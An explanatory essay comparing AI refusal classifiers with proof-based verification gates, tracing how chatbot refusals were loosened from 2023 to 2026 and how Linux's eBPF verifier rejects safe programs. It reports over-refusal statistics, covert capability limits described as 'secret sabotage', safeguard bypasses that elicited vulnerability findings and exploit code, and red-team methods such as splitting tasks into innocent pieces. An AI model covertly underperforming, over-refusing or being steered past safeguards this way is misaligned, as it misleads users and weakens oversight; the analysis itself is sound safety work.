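# What the loosening of AI refusal classifiers predicts for formal verification gates

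## How a refusal classifier and a proof gate each say no

Companies that offer AI chatbots use automatic filters to block dangerous requests and answers. The filters also block some harmless material, and the companies have repeatedly loosened them in response to user complaints. A different kind of gate, now coming into use around AI systems, releases an output only when a machine-checked proof shows that the output meets a written specification. This gate also blocks things that people had good reason to want. Whether its operators will also loosen it in response to complaints, and what would remain of the guarantee if they did, depends on what each gate computes before it blocks something, because the computation determines what an operator can change.

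### A score and a threshold

A refusal classifier is a trained model, usually smaller than the chatbot it guards, that reads a request or an answer and scores it for harm. When the score exceeds the operator's threshold, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the second approach for Claude Fable 5.

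Such a gate can block an acceptable output, which is a false rejection, or release an unacceptable one, which is a false acceptance. It blocks output x when the score s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. If the operator raises the threshold to τ′, the gate also releases every output that scores between τ and τ′. Some of these are acceptable outputs, the false rejections that the operator wanted to remove, and the others are new false acceptances. The number of each depends on how well the scores separate acceptable from unacceptable outputs, but an operator who moves only the threshold cannot choose to release only the acceptable ones.

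*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. The filter pairs one classifier for requests with another for answers. To set their thresholds, *Constitutional Classifiers* first fixed caps on false rejections, then tried different combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. One cap allowed at most 0.5% more false rejections than an unguarded system on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On 5,000 sampled conversations from Claude.ai, the finished filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38%.

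Retraining changes the scores themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a redesigned system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the earlier 0.38%. Testers also found serious weaknesses in it at a lower rate than in any other version they tried. The new classifiers evaluate each answer together with the request behind it, and a first stage that uses little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage instead of refusing them. Both kinds of error can therefore fall together, so a falling refusal rate alone is poor evidence that protection has weakened. Retraining cannot guarantee anything about a particular output, because a low score is still an estimate.

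### Proved, refuted or unknown

A proof gate works from a specification, a formal statement of what an acceptable output is, and does not score outputs. A proof covers only what the specification states.

One common engine for such a gate is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The system first expresses the output in logic. It then gives the solver that expression together with the negation of the specification, which amounts to asking for a case in which this output breaks the rule. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that fixes the language for these solvers, allows three replies:

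- "unsat": the solver has established that no such case exists, so the output meets the specification and the gate releases it.
- "sat": the solver has found such a case. The values it found are a counterexample, which a person can read and check.
- "unknown": the search was inconclusive, because of resource limits, the solver's own incompleteness or some other reason.

*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon Web Services article on checking chatbot answers, gives a small example of a refutation. A lender's rule excludes conventional mortgages when the down payment is under 20% of the price. A chatbot answers that a customer with $30,000 to put down on a $350,000 house qualifies for one. The solver calculates that the down payment is 8.57%, reports the answer as invalid, and identifies the rule it violates.

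People easily misread the third reply. A proof gate blocks on "unknown" just as it blocks on a counterexample, and from the outside the two look alike, but "unknown" is no evidence that the output is harmful or even that it breaks the specification. The manual for GNATprove, a tool that proves properties of programs in SPARK (a subset of the Ada language designed for proof), has a list that makes the point well. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* gives six reasons why a check may remain unproved:

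1. The code is wrong.
2. The assertion about the code is wrong.
3. The programmer has left out some other statement that the proof needs.
4. The tool's model of the language cannot handle the feature in question, floating-point arithmetic being one example.
5. The prover ran out of time.
6. The prover is not clever enough.

Only the first is a fault in the program. In the last four cases the program may be correct, so the manual advises adding annotations, raising the proof effort or trying another prover.

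A proof gate's guarantee therefore applies to the outputs it accepts. A released output has a proof and a refuted output has a counterexample, but an output that ended in "unknown" has neither. An operator would be wrong to tell the user that the gate found a problem with such an output, and also wrong to release it because the gate found none. A classifier's block differs because a high score is at least some evidence of harm, though the strength of that evidence depends on the classifier's training.

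### Why a sound gate blocks compliant outputs

In terms borrowed from program analysis, a proof gate is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, given its model and assumptions. It is complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification, so an incomplete gate rejects some compliant outputs. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor, defines the terms in much the same way in Communications of the ACM, and explains why the more familiar "false positive" causes confusion. Rejecting a harmless case is a false positive if the tool looks for violations, but a false negative if it checks for good behaviour. "False rejection" and "false acceptance" keep the same meaning in both cases.

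Soundness and completeness are relative to the specification, whereas false rejections and false acceptances depend on which outputs are actually acceptable. So a complete gate will produce false rejections if its specification is stricter than anyone needs, and a sound gate will release bad outputs if its specification omits a requirement.

A gate can be sound simply by rejecting everything, like a bank that declines every card payment (Meyer's example). Meyer considers soundness more important than completeness, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But in the same article he writes that "false alarms kill an analyzer", which he calls the golden rule of anyone who has worked with these tools, and he concludes that a tool must come very close to completeness for people to adopt it. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurements. If he is right, proof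 gates face much the same pressure from users as refusal classifiers do.

Rice's theorem prevents that pressure from being relieved completely when the outputs are programs. If some programs have a given property of what they do when they run and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

A gate that always answers and never accepts a program that breaks the rules must therefore reject some programs that comply. A better prover can reduce these rejections but cannot eliminate them. The verifier that checks small extension programs before the Linux kernel runs them has this limitation. *ePass* (Huang, 2025) explains that the verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe on every path, even if the program would run safely.

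The theorem applies to languages in which one can write any program. Designers can avoid it by restricting the language until every question they care about is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always ends with the right answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a language from Amazon Web Services, in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar has no general loops, so evaluating a rule always terminates. The system denies any request that no rule explicitly permits. Its designers chose the language's constructs so that a sound and complete translation could turn rules into formulas that a solver can decide. On their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

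One demonstration used a small to-do application that barred interns from creating lists. The ban was folded into another rule, and a solver checked whether the new rules permitted the same requests as the old ones. The solver showed that they did not by producing a counterexample, in which an intern could view the lists he owned under the old rules but not under the new ones.

Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that the more a language can express, the harder it is to keep it fast, safe and open to exact analysis. An operator whose rule needs more than Cedar can express has to approximate it or enforce it somewhere else. In return, the operator can compare policies exactly, which a classifier does not offer. *AutoCedar* (2026) relies on the fact that, for policies in the supported part of the language, a solver can decide whether one policy permits everything that another permits. So when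 someone loosens a rule, the solver can show that the new version permits requests that the old one refused, and give an example. People still have to decide whether those requests should be allowed.

Soundness is defined "given the gate's model and assumptions", and real tools fall short of it in several ways. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto about program analysis, observes that makers of practical whole-program tools choose to give up some soundness for precision and speed. The Linux verifier has let through unsafe programs, some of which read uninitialised memory, and Huang traces real security vulnerabilities to such gaps. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports four bugs found while trying to prove Cedar's policy validator correct, and another 21 found in various components by random testing. The team fixed these bugs, but a formal model had evidently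 not been enough to keep them out. Some solvers reduce the amount of code that one has to trust. According to its documentation, *SMT Solver Outputs*, the widely available solver cvc5 can print a proof of an "unsat" reply, which others can check independently.

An independent check of that kind doesn't help if the premises are bad. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* shows it proving a plainly false assertion because the program's assumptions contradict one another. By default, Dafny gives no warning. Proofs also depend on their premises in more ambitious schemes, such as the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where the proof holds relative to a mathematical model of the world.

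### The released set and the proved share

A little notation separates the changes that leave the guarantee alone from those that do not. Let M(S) be the set of outputs that meet specification S. Let A(S,B) be the set of outputs that the prover proves to meet S within time limit B, where the limit may cap time, memory or reasoning steps. For a sound prover,

A(S,B) ⊆ M(S), whatever B is.

An operator can cut the time limit to a tenth or multiply it by a hundred without the gate accepting any output that violates the specification. The limit only affects how many compliant outputs the gate rejects, and that number can be erratic. GNATprove allows each proof attempt one second by default, and AdaCore's *Formal Verification with GNATprove* warns that results under a timeout may differ with the load on the machine, so the tool also offers a limit in reasoning steps. This instability is a nuisance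 for users, but it doesn't make completed proofs any less valid.

Suppose the operator replaces S with a weaker specification S′, for example by deleting one of its clauses. Every output that meets S also meets S′, so M(S) ⊆ M(S′). The prover is still sound, so A(S′,B) ⊆ M(S′). But M(S′) may contain outputs that violate S, and the gate can now release them with valid proofs that they meet S′.

In practice gates also release outputs that have no proof. Write W for the outputs that someone has released under a waiver, that is, a recorded decision to do without a proof. Write E for outputs in an exempt class, to which the operator does not apply the gate, and T for outputs that the system releases by default when the prover runs out of time. The released set is then

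R = A(S,B) ∪ W ∪ E ∪ T,

where W, E and T count only outputs without a proof. The proved share is the fraction of released outputs that carry an accepted proof of the current specification:

p = |A(S,B)| / |R|.

A gate that releases nothing without a proof has p = 1. Some tools already keep similar records. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, GNATprove's summary table has one column for checks that a user has justified by hand and another for checks with neither a proof nor a justification.

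Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 comply with the specification and 100 do not, and suppose the specification captures exactly what people want. Raising the prover's time limit from 10 seconds to 60 increases the number of outputs it proves compliant from 600 to 700. None of the 100 noncompliant outputs pass at either limit. At 60 seconds, the gate still blocks 200 compliant outputs, and their owners complain.

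The operator has two quick remedies. The first is to release every output on which the solver times out. If the solver refutes 70 of the 100 violators and times out on the other 30, the gate releases all 900 compliant outputs and those 30 violators. The second is to drop the clause that is hardest to prove. The gate then releases the 200 stuck outputs, along with 40 violators that broke only that clause.

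| Invented setting | Compliant outputs released | Violators released | False rejections | Proved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second limit | 600 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| 60-second limit | 700 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 60 seconds, release on timeout | 900 | 30 | 0 | 75% |
| 60 seconds, one clause dropped | 900 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, releasing on timeout does less damage than dropping the clause, and it immediately lowers the proved share to 700 out of 930. Dropping the clause lets in more violators but leaves the proved share at 100%, because all 940 proofs check against the new specification. To notice the change, someone would have to keep the old specification and run it again, and then only 700 of the 940 would pass. With different numbers, releasing on timeout could easily have done more damage, but it would still be the only one of the two changes visible in the proved share.

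Weakening a specification sometimes corrects an error. If the deleted clause forbade something harmless, the 40 "violators" were false rejections. The operator cannot tell from the proofs whether the deletion was a correction or a mistake.

### Where a proof gate can be loosened

With no threshold to move, an operator under pressure has six other places to turn:

- The specification. The operator can delete a clause, narrow its scope or add an assumption. Every later proof remains valid and may mean less.
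- The time limit. A longer limit cuts false rejections at the price of delay and computing cost. It leaves the guarantee intact as long as running out of time still means a block.
- Waivers, which let through one output or one check at a time and leave a record. Their effect depends on how many there are and on who reads the record.
- Exempt classes. Here a single decision can take a whole category of outputs, users or code out of the gate's reach, and nobody has to look at the individual cases afterwards.
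- The translation into logic. When the output or the rule starts out as ordinary language, some other component has to turn it into formulas before the solver can begin. Buliani and colleagues use language models for this step and claim mathematical soundness only for the solver's step after it. A more lenient reading of the text can change the verdict while specification and solver stay the same.
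- Advisory mode, in which the gate reports its verdict and does not block. Amazon's checks on chatbot answers work this way, under the name "detect mode", and the customer's application decides what to do with each finding. If that application serves every answer regardless, R is the whole set of outputs, and in the invented example at 60 seconds the proved share would be 70%.

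## How chatbot refusals were loosened, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot makers began loosening refusals in 2023, when few of them had a separate classifier whose threshold they could raise. Chatbots then refused because of their training or their system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, so a company that wanted fewer refusals had to change one or the other.

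### From Llama 2 to safe completions

Users of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released that November, complained about refusals that made no sense. In one widely shared example, Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) already included much the same question. The test has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. With Meta's system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. In response to users' complaints, Meta stopped supplying the prompt by default in August 2023.

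Anthropic loosened its models' refusals by retraining them. It reported that Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model in March 2024, wrongly refused about 9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with about 35% for Claude 2.1.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a much larger test, OR-Bench (2024), by having language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. It has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. So in 2024 a model with a low refusal rate was usually more permissive, though a correlation across models doesn't prove that any one company had to trade one error for the other.

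In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to give more weight to users' freedom to explore controversial subjects. That August, it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. The new training focused on the answer instead, rewarding the most helpful one that stayed within the safety policy. For example, a model can give general safety advice about fireworks but leave out the details of an ignition system. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor, o3, in its own tests.

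### Tighter filters in the spring of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was running separate classifiers around its models, and the year's first wave of complaints came after it tightened them. The company released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Users soon found that an updated classifier was blocking ordinary programming conversations, work in structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register, counts more than 30 reports in April on GitHub, where users of the programming tool Claude Code report problems. Some users approved for cybersecurity work said the filter did not apply their exemption when they used the model through the API, the interface for other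 companies' software.

Thirty reports are weak evidence about the rate of blocks, because SC Media describes a steep rise since October 2025 but does not give the number of people using Claude Code in either month. Some of the blocks may also have been ordinary software faults. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes blocks on requests as trivial as changing a flag from true to false. The same prompt failed more often the more it was repeated, which looks more like a bug than a response to its content.

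Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June with much broader restrictions. Until then, Anthropic's biology classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and notified users when it did. Other classifiers covered cybersecurity and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

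Anthropic said that at least one of these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The share must have been far higher for someone who mostly asks about biology. The company admitted that the filters were stricter than it would have liked, and said it had chosen to release early with broad filters and narrow them later. SC Media reported that security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, were quick to complain that Fable 5 blocked harmless work.

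Another restriction caused a louder protest. Anthropic had made Fable 5 give less effective help with research on frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) points out that the company agreed only to make the restriction visible, not to lift it.

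Outside pressure could also make refusals stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its own tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. When it announced the model's return, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also caused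 more false rejections during routine coding and debugging.

### August: fewer biology questions rerouted

The first large loosening came on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic expected the difference to show mainly in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and in clinical work by health professionals.

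The update's retrained classifier was better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which serve both legitimate research and weapons work. Anthropic also narrowed its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get past. A diagram in the announcement shows the boundary between allowed and blocked content moving towards the dual-use side. The company has not said how much of the 85% came from the better classifier and how much from the narrower margin, which is the change that risks more false acceptances.

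After the August update, requests about dual-use biology (virology, toxicology and molecular design) still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. The filter had loosened steeply since Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic was still restricting more biology on its best public model than it had before June, when its classifiers covered only a narrow set of bioweapons questions.

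The weaker model that answered blocked questions had also improved. In June a blocked biology question went to Opus 4.8, and by August it went to the newer Opus 5. This upgrade did not change what the classifier blocked, but a user whose question still triggered it could expect a better answer.

### September: a smaller prohibition in cybersecurity

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% improvement and attributes it partly to a change in what the model may do. Users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them.

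The old rules were public. In July, Anthropic had listed four categories of cybersecurity use:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware and other malicious software. The classifiers aimed to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use, which included penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit development and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. The classifiers aimed to block this as well, until the company had better ways to restrict it to people it trusted.
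- Low-risk dual use. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find belonged here. Anthropic regarded such work as mostly defensive but still blocked a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin.
- Benign use, such as debugging and secure coding, which the classifiers blocked only by mistake or because it fell inside the margin.

September's rules moved the line for vulnerability research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while the classifiers continue to block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software ships. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The new line is probably also easier to enforce, because detecting source code in a request is much simpler for a classifier than determining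 whether another model could have found the same flaw.

Anthropic redefined the prohibition here. A request to search source code for a serious flaw might score as high for "vulnerability research" as it did in July, but the gate would now let it through because Anthropic no longer prohibits such searches.

The change makes the 60% hard to interpret because the launch post describes it in two ways. Anthropic first says that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, its term for false rejections. It later tells Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions also include correct blocks, and blocks that were correct under July's rules but would be mistakes under September's.

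Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old safeguards intervened 100 times: 40 times on searches of source code, 40 times on other harmless work and 20 times on requests that remain prohibited. The new rules permit the 40 searches, so the classifier has to drop another 20 interventions to bring the total down by 60%. Users would see the same reduction whether all 20 came from harmless work, which would make the classifier more accurate, or 10 came from harmless work and 10 from prohibited requests that now get through.

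The biology figure is similarly ambiguous. In August Anthropic applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August wording is right and the new classifier still catches every request it should, then at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch involved dual-use or harmful requests, and the rest were false rejections. That is believable for a filter that blocked nearly all biology. The September wording doesn't support this calculation.

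Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters remained relatively strict. In tests on samples of real traffic, they blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The system card attributes the remaining strictness to a safety margin that Anthropic kept wide because the new model is more capable. The release also tightened one safeguard. New API accounts could no longer edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, which is a known way to distill a model. Anthropic expected this change to break a small number of customers' own integrations once it applied to everyone.

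Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder Joseph Perla says that his company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic presented the September changes as a response to customer feedback. But on the day it launched Fable 5, before those customers could complain, it had already promised to narrow the filters, so the complaints cannot be the whole explanation. They may have affected which filters it narrowed first, and how quickly.

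### Different rules for verified users

Anthropic made access to the work that stayed blocked depend on who was asking. It explained in its July list why a better classifier would not have been enough. A penetration test and a criminal intrusion can involve identical steps, but they differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A request contains little reliable evidence of either. The model does not judge such claims well either. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

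Anthropic therefore checks identity outside the conversation. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology filters but keeps the other safeguards on. By 1 September it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. A Cyber Verification Program already offered some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. For the time being, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

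These programmes leave the public filter as strict as before. A researcher who joins one may see most of her false rejections disappear, while the public refusal rate need not change. For members, protection then depends on the vetting and on nobody stealing or lending an account.

### Whether more harmful answers got through

None of these announcements shows how many false acceptances the changes caused. For biology, Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The August post gives no rate before or after the update.

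The evidence on cybersecurity is more extensive and mostly reassuring. The Fable 5.1 classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's collection of harmful examples. The company also runs an automated attacker against each model. The attacker gets up to 400 calls to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files, is told when a request has been blocked, and can go back and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5.

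Anthropic also hired outside firms to test the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of these, the testers split the task into innocent-looking pieces, and only four of those 10 sessions produced an exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request harmful or dual-use information 200 times and got something useful twice.

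The September rule change also affected what these testers could count as a failure. Anthropic dismissed the eleventh Trajectory Labs break because the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which the policy now permits. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which is also permitted, according to the system card. In June, when Amazon's researchers got broadly similar behaviour from Fable 5, it counted as a bypass serious enough for the government to restrict the model. Anthropic argued even then that the behaviour was harmless, and the tests on weaker models support that view. Still, the only way to find out what the policy change let through would be to score the results again under July's rules.

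In one published comparison, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests worse than Fable 5. Anthropic sends each model a standard set of clearly harmful requests and records how often the model avoids giving harmful help. Through the API, with no system prompt, that rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so potentially harmful answers rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. Wrong refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 0.01% to zero. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the two models avoided harmful help at almost the same rate, 99.53% and 99.54%.

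Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so the figures measure the model's own behaviour, not the September filters. The company also grades strictly, and it marked down many answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. The comparison still illustrates how a product's filters and prompts can hide a decline in the underlying model.

No outside body appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of false acceptances for either update. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards in June, before the loosening, and by Anthropic's account found both extraordinarily strong. Complaints cannot replace such a measurement, because someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, unlike someone whose harmless request is refused. Outside evidence may also become scarcer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic required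 all traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks. With Fable 5.1, it allowed eligible customers to use the model with no retention until a new system arrives. Under that system, customers will store the data and, by default, do any human review themselves.

### The changes by mechanism

Grouping the changes by what the company altered shows how little of the record depends on a threshold.

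| What the company altered | Examples | Needs a threshold? | Counterpart at a proof gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuracy of the model or classifier | Claude 3; part of the August biology update | No | A stronger prover |
| The threshold or safety margin | Part of the August biology update | Yes | None |
| The prohibition | OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025; searches of source code, September 2026 | No | A weaker specification |
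| The group of users it covers | The two verification programmes | No | An exempt class |
| The consequence of a block | Safe completions; rerouting to Opus | No | A substitute output, or advisory mode |

A stronger prover is the safest of these changes for a proof gate because, unlike a retrained classifier, it preserves the guarantee as long as the prover is sound. Redefining what is prohibited carries over to proof gates most directly. Anthropic decided that searching source code for vulnerabilities was acceptable, and the operator of a proof gate can likewise delete a clause after deciding that what it forbids is acceptable. The proofs will still check, just as Fable 5.1 passed tests that Anthropic scored under its new policy. An exemption for verified users carries over just as easily.

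Rerouting works for Anthropic because the substitute is less dangerous. The company found that Fable 5.1 with its filters on gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 alone, because nearly all the relevant requests were rerouted to Opus 4.8. A proof gate could likewise keep its guarantee by replacing an unproved output with a simpler one that it can prove, or with a fixed safe default. The guarantee would not cover a substitute that was also unproved.

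## The Linux eBPF verifier: a proof gate under years of complaint

The Linux kernel has had a proof gate since 2014, and developers have complained about its false rejections for years. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and every running program. eBPF (originally "extended Berkeley Packet Filter") lets people add small programs to the kernel while it runs. These programs can drop unwanted network packets, record which files a process opens or choose which task a processor runs next. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel loads an eBPF program only after a component called the verifier has shown that the program is safe.

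"Safe" has a fairly narrow meaning here. *Rex*, a 2025 USENIX ATC paper by Jia, Qin and colleagues, lists five requirements. The program may use only memory that the kernel has made available to it, and must treat the data there as the right type. It must release any locks and other resources it takes, it must finish, and it must not overflow its stack, a small area of working memory. A firewall program that lets every packet through would pass, because the verifier does not check whether a program does its job.

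These requirements serve as the gate's specification, but they exist mainly as code inside the verifier. A reader of the Linux news site LWN complained about this in a comment on Alden's *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (2025) and asked whether someone should write a formal specification of what the verifier should accept.

### How the verifier checks a program

The verifier works in two steps, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. It first maps the paths through the program and rejects it if it has unreachable instructions or, in the original design, a loop. It then simulates every path from the first instruction and records what each register (a slot that holds one value) and each part of the stack could contain.

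Because the program's inputs aren't known in advance, the verifier tracks the range of values each register could hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives some small examples. If a register holds a number between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. If a register holds a number between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the verifier follows one branch with the range 11 to 15 and the other with 5 to 10. It also tracks which individual bits are certain. It accepts the program only if every path it explores passes every check.

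Branches add to the verifier's work. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *LPC25 State Pruning* (2025), gives the example of a six-instruction program in which the second instruction may skip the third. Both paths go through the last three instructions, so the verifier has to simulate nine instructions instead of six. Ten such branches in a row would produce 1,024 paths. To save work, the verifier uses a technique developers call pruning. It stores its records at certain points and abandons a path that arrives with a record equivalent to one it has already dealt with.

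Even with pruning, some programs would take too long to verify, so the verifier stops after simulating a million instructions and rejects the program. Alden (2025), in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*, explains that the verifier has to assume a program runs too long unless it can prove otherwise.

A program can also fail well within the limit because ranges are a crude summary. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two stack traces, which are records of the functions a computer was executing, into one 800-byte buffer. The first trace takes up some number of bytes, n. The second starts at position n and may use at most the remaining 800 − n bytes, so it can never run past the end:

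n + (800 − n) = 800.

The verifier tracks the starting position and the maximum length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It doesn't record that one determines the other, so adding them gives a range of 0 to 1,600. Since a sum in that range might overflow the buffer when the second trace is written, the verifier rejects a safe program.

### What false rejections cost developers

Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects for changes that developers had made to get past the verifier. They looked at Cilium, which handles networking and security for large clusters of machines, and at Aya and Katran, among others. They found 72 such changes and confirmed that the original program had been safe in every case. Their table sorts the workarounds as follows:

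| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program to fit the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changing the program to assist the analysis | 15 |
| Working around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Writing a new version of an existing function | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, probably because the table includes two further cases that the researchers took from other papers.

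One of those papers describes BMC, which speeds up the caching system Memcached by answering requests inside the kernel. BMC's developers designed it as two eBPF programs but had to split it into seven, connected by tail calls, in which one program ends by starting the next. They also had to restrict the size of the data BMC could handle, because a loop over longer messages exceeded the limit. This restriction made BMC less capable for reasons unrelated to safety.

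The compiler cases arise because developers write in C or Rust, but the verifier reads the bytecode that the compiler produces. In one example from Cilium, the compiler used a 32-bit instruction to copy a memory address, so the verifier treated the address as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it to read memory. The developers rewrote the line in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it. Many programs pass only if the developer compiles them at one particular optimisation level. The verifier evolved alongside the LLVM compiler, and *BPF Kernel Verifier meets GCC* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the verifier has trouble with code from GCC, the other major compiler.

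In all these cases developers changed their programs and left the gate as it was. Chatbot users similarly reword blocked requests, but someone who rewords a harmful request until it scores below the threshold has found a false acceptance. If the verifier is sound, a developer who rewrites a program until it passes ends up with a safe program, even if the first version was unsafe.

The 72 cases show the kinds of trouble developers had, but they cannot give a rate of false rejection, and they leave out people who gave up. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rate. The researchers collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, rebuilt the programs and tried to load them into one recent kernel version. The kernel rejected 235. For 191 of these, the eventual repair changed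 the program's source code, and the researchers count them as program bugs, such as a missing check that an address is valid. The other 44, or 19%, had correct source code. The compiler was at fault in 18 of them, the user's setup in 14 and the verifier in 12.

Zheng and colleagues judged the program to be at fault in most of the complaints they could reproduce. But the 19% figure may underestimate false rejections. They sorted cases by where the repair was made, so a safe program could count as buggy if its developer rewrote it to satisfy the verifier, as developers did in many of the cases in *Rex*. They also dropped programs that the recent kernel accepted, which may include false rejections that earlier improvements had already fixed. The 14 setup problems, however, are little evidence of the verifier's precision either way.

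Developers often cannot tell which kind of rejection they have received. In 47% of the 235 cases, the error code was EINVAL, which means only "invalid argument". The most common error message covered nine different causes. The message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier, where the verifier lost a fact the proof needed.

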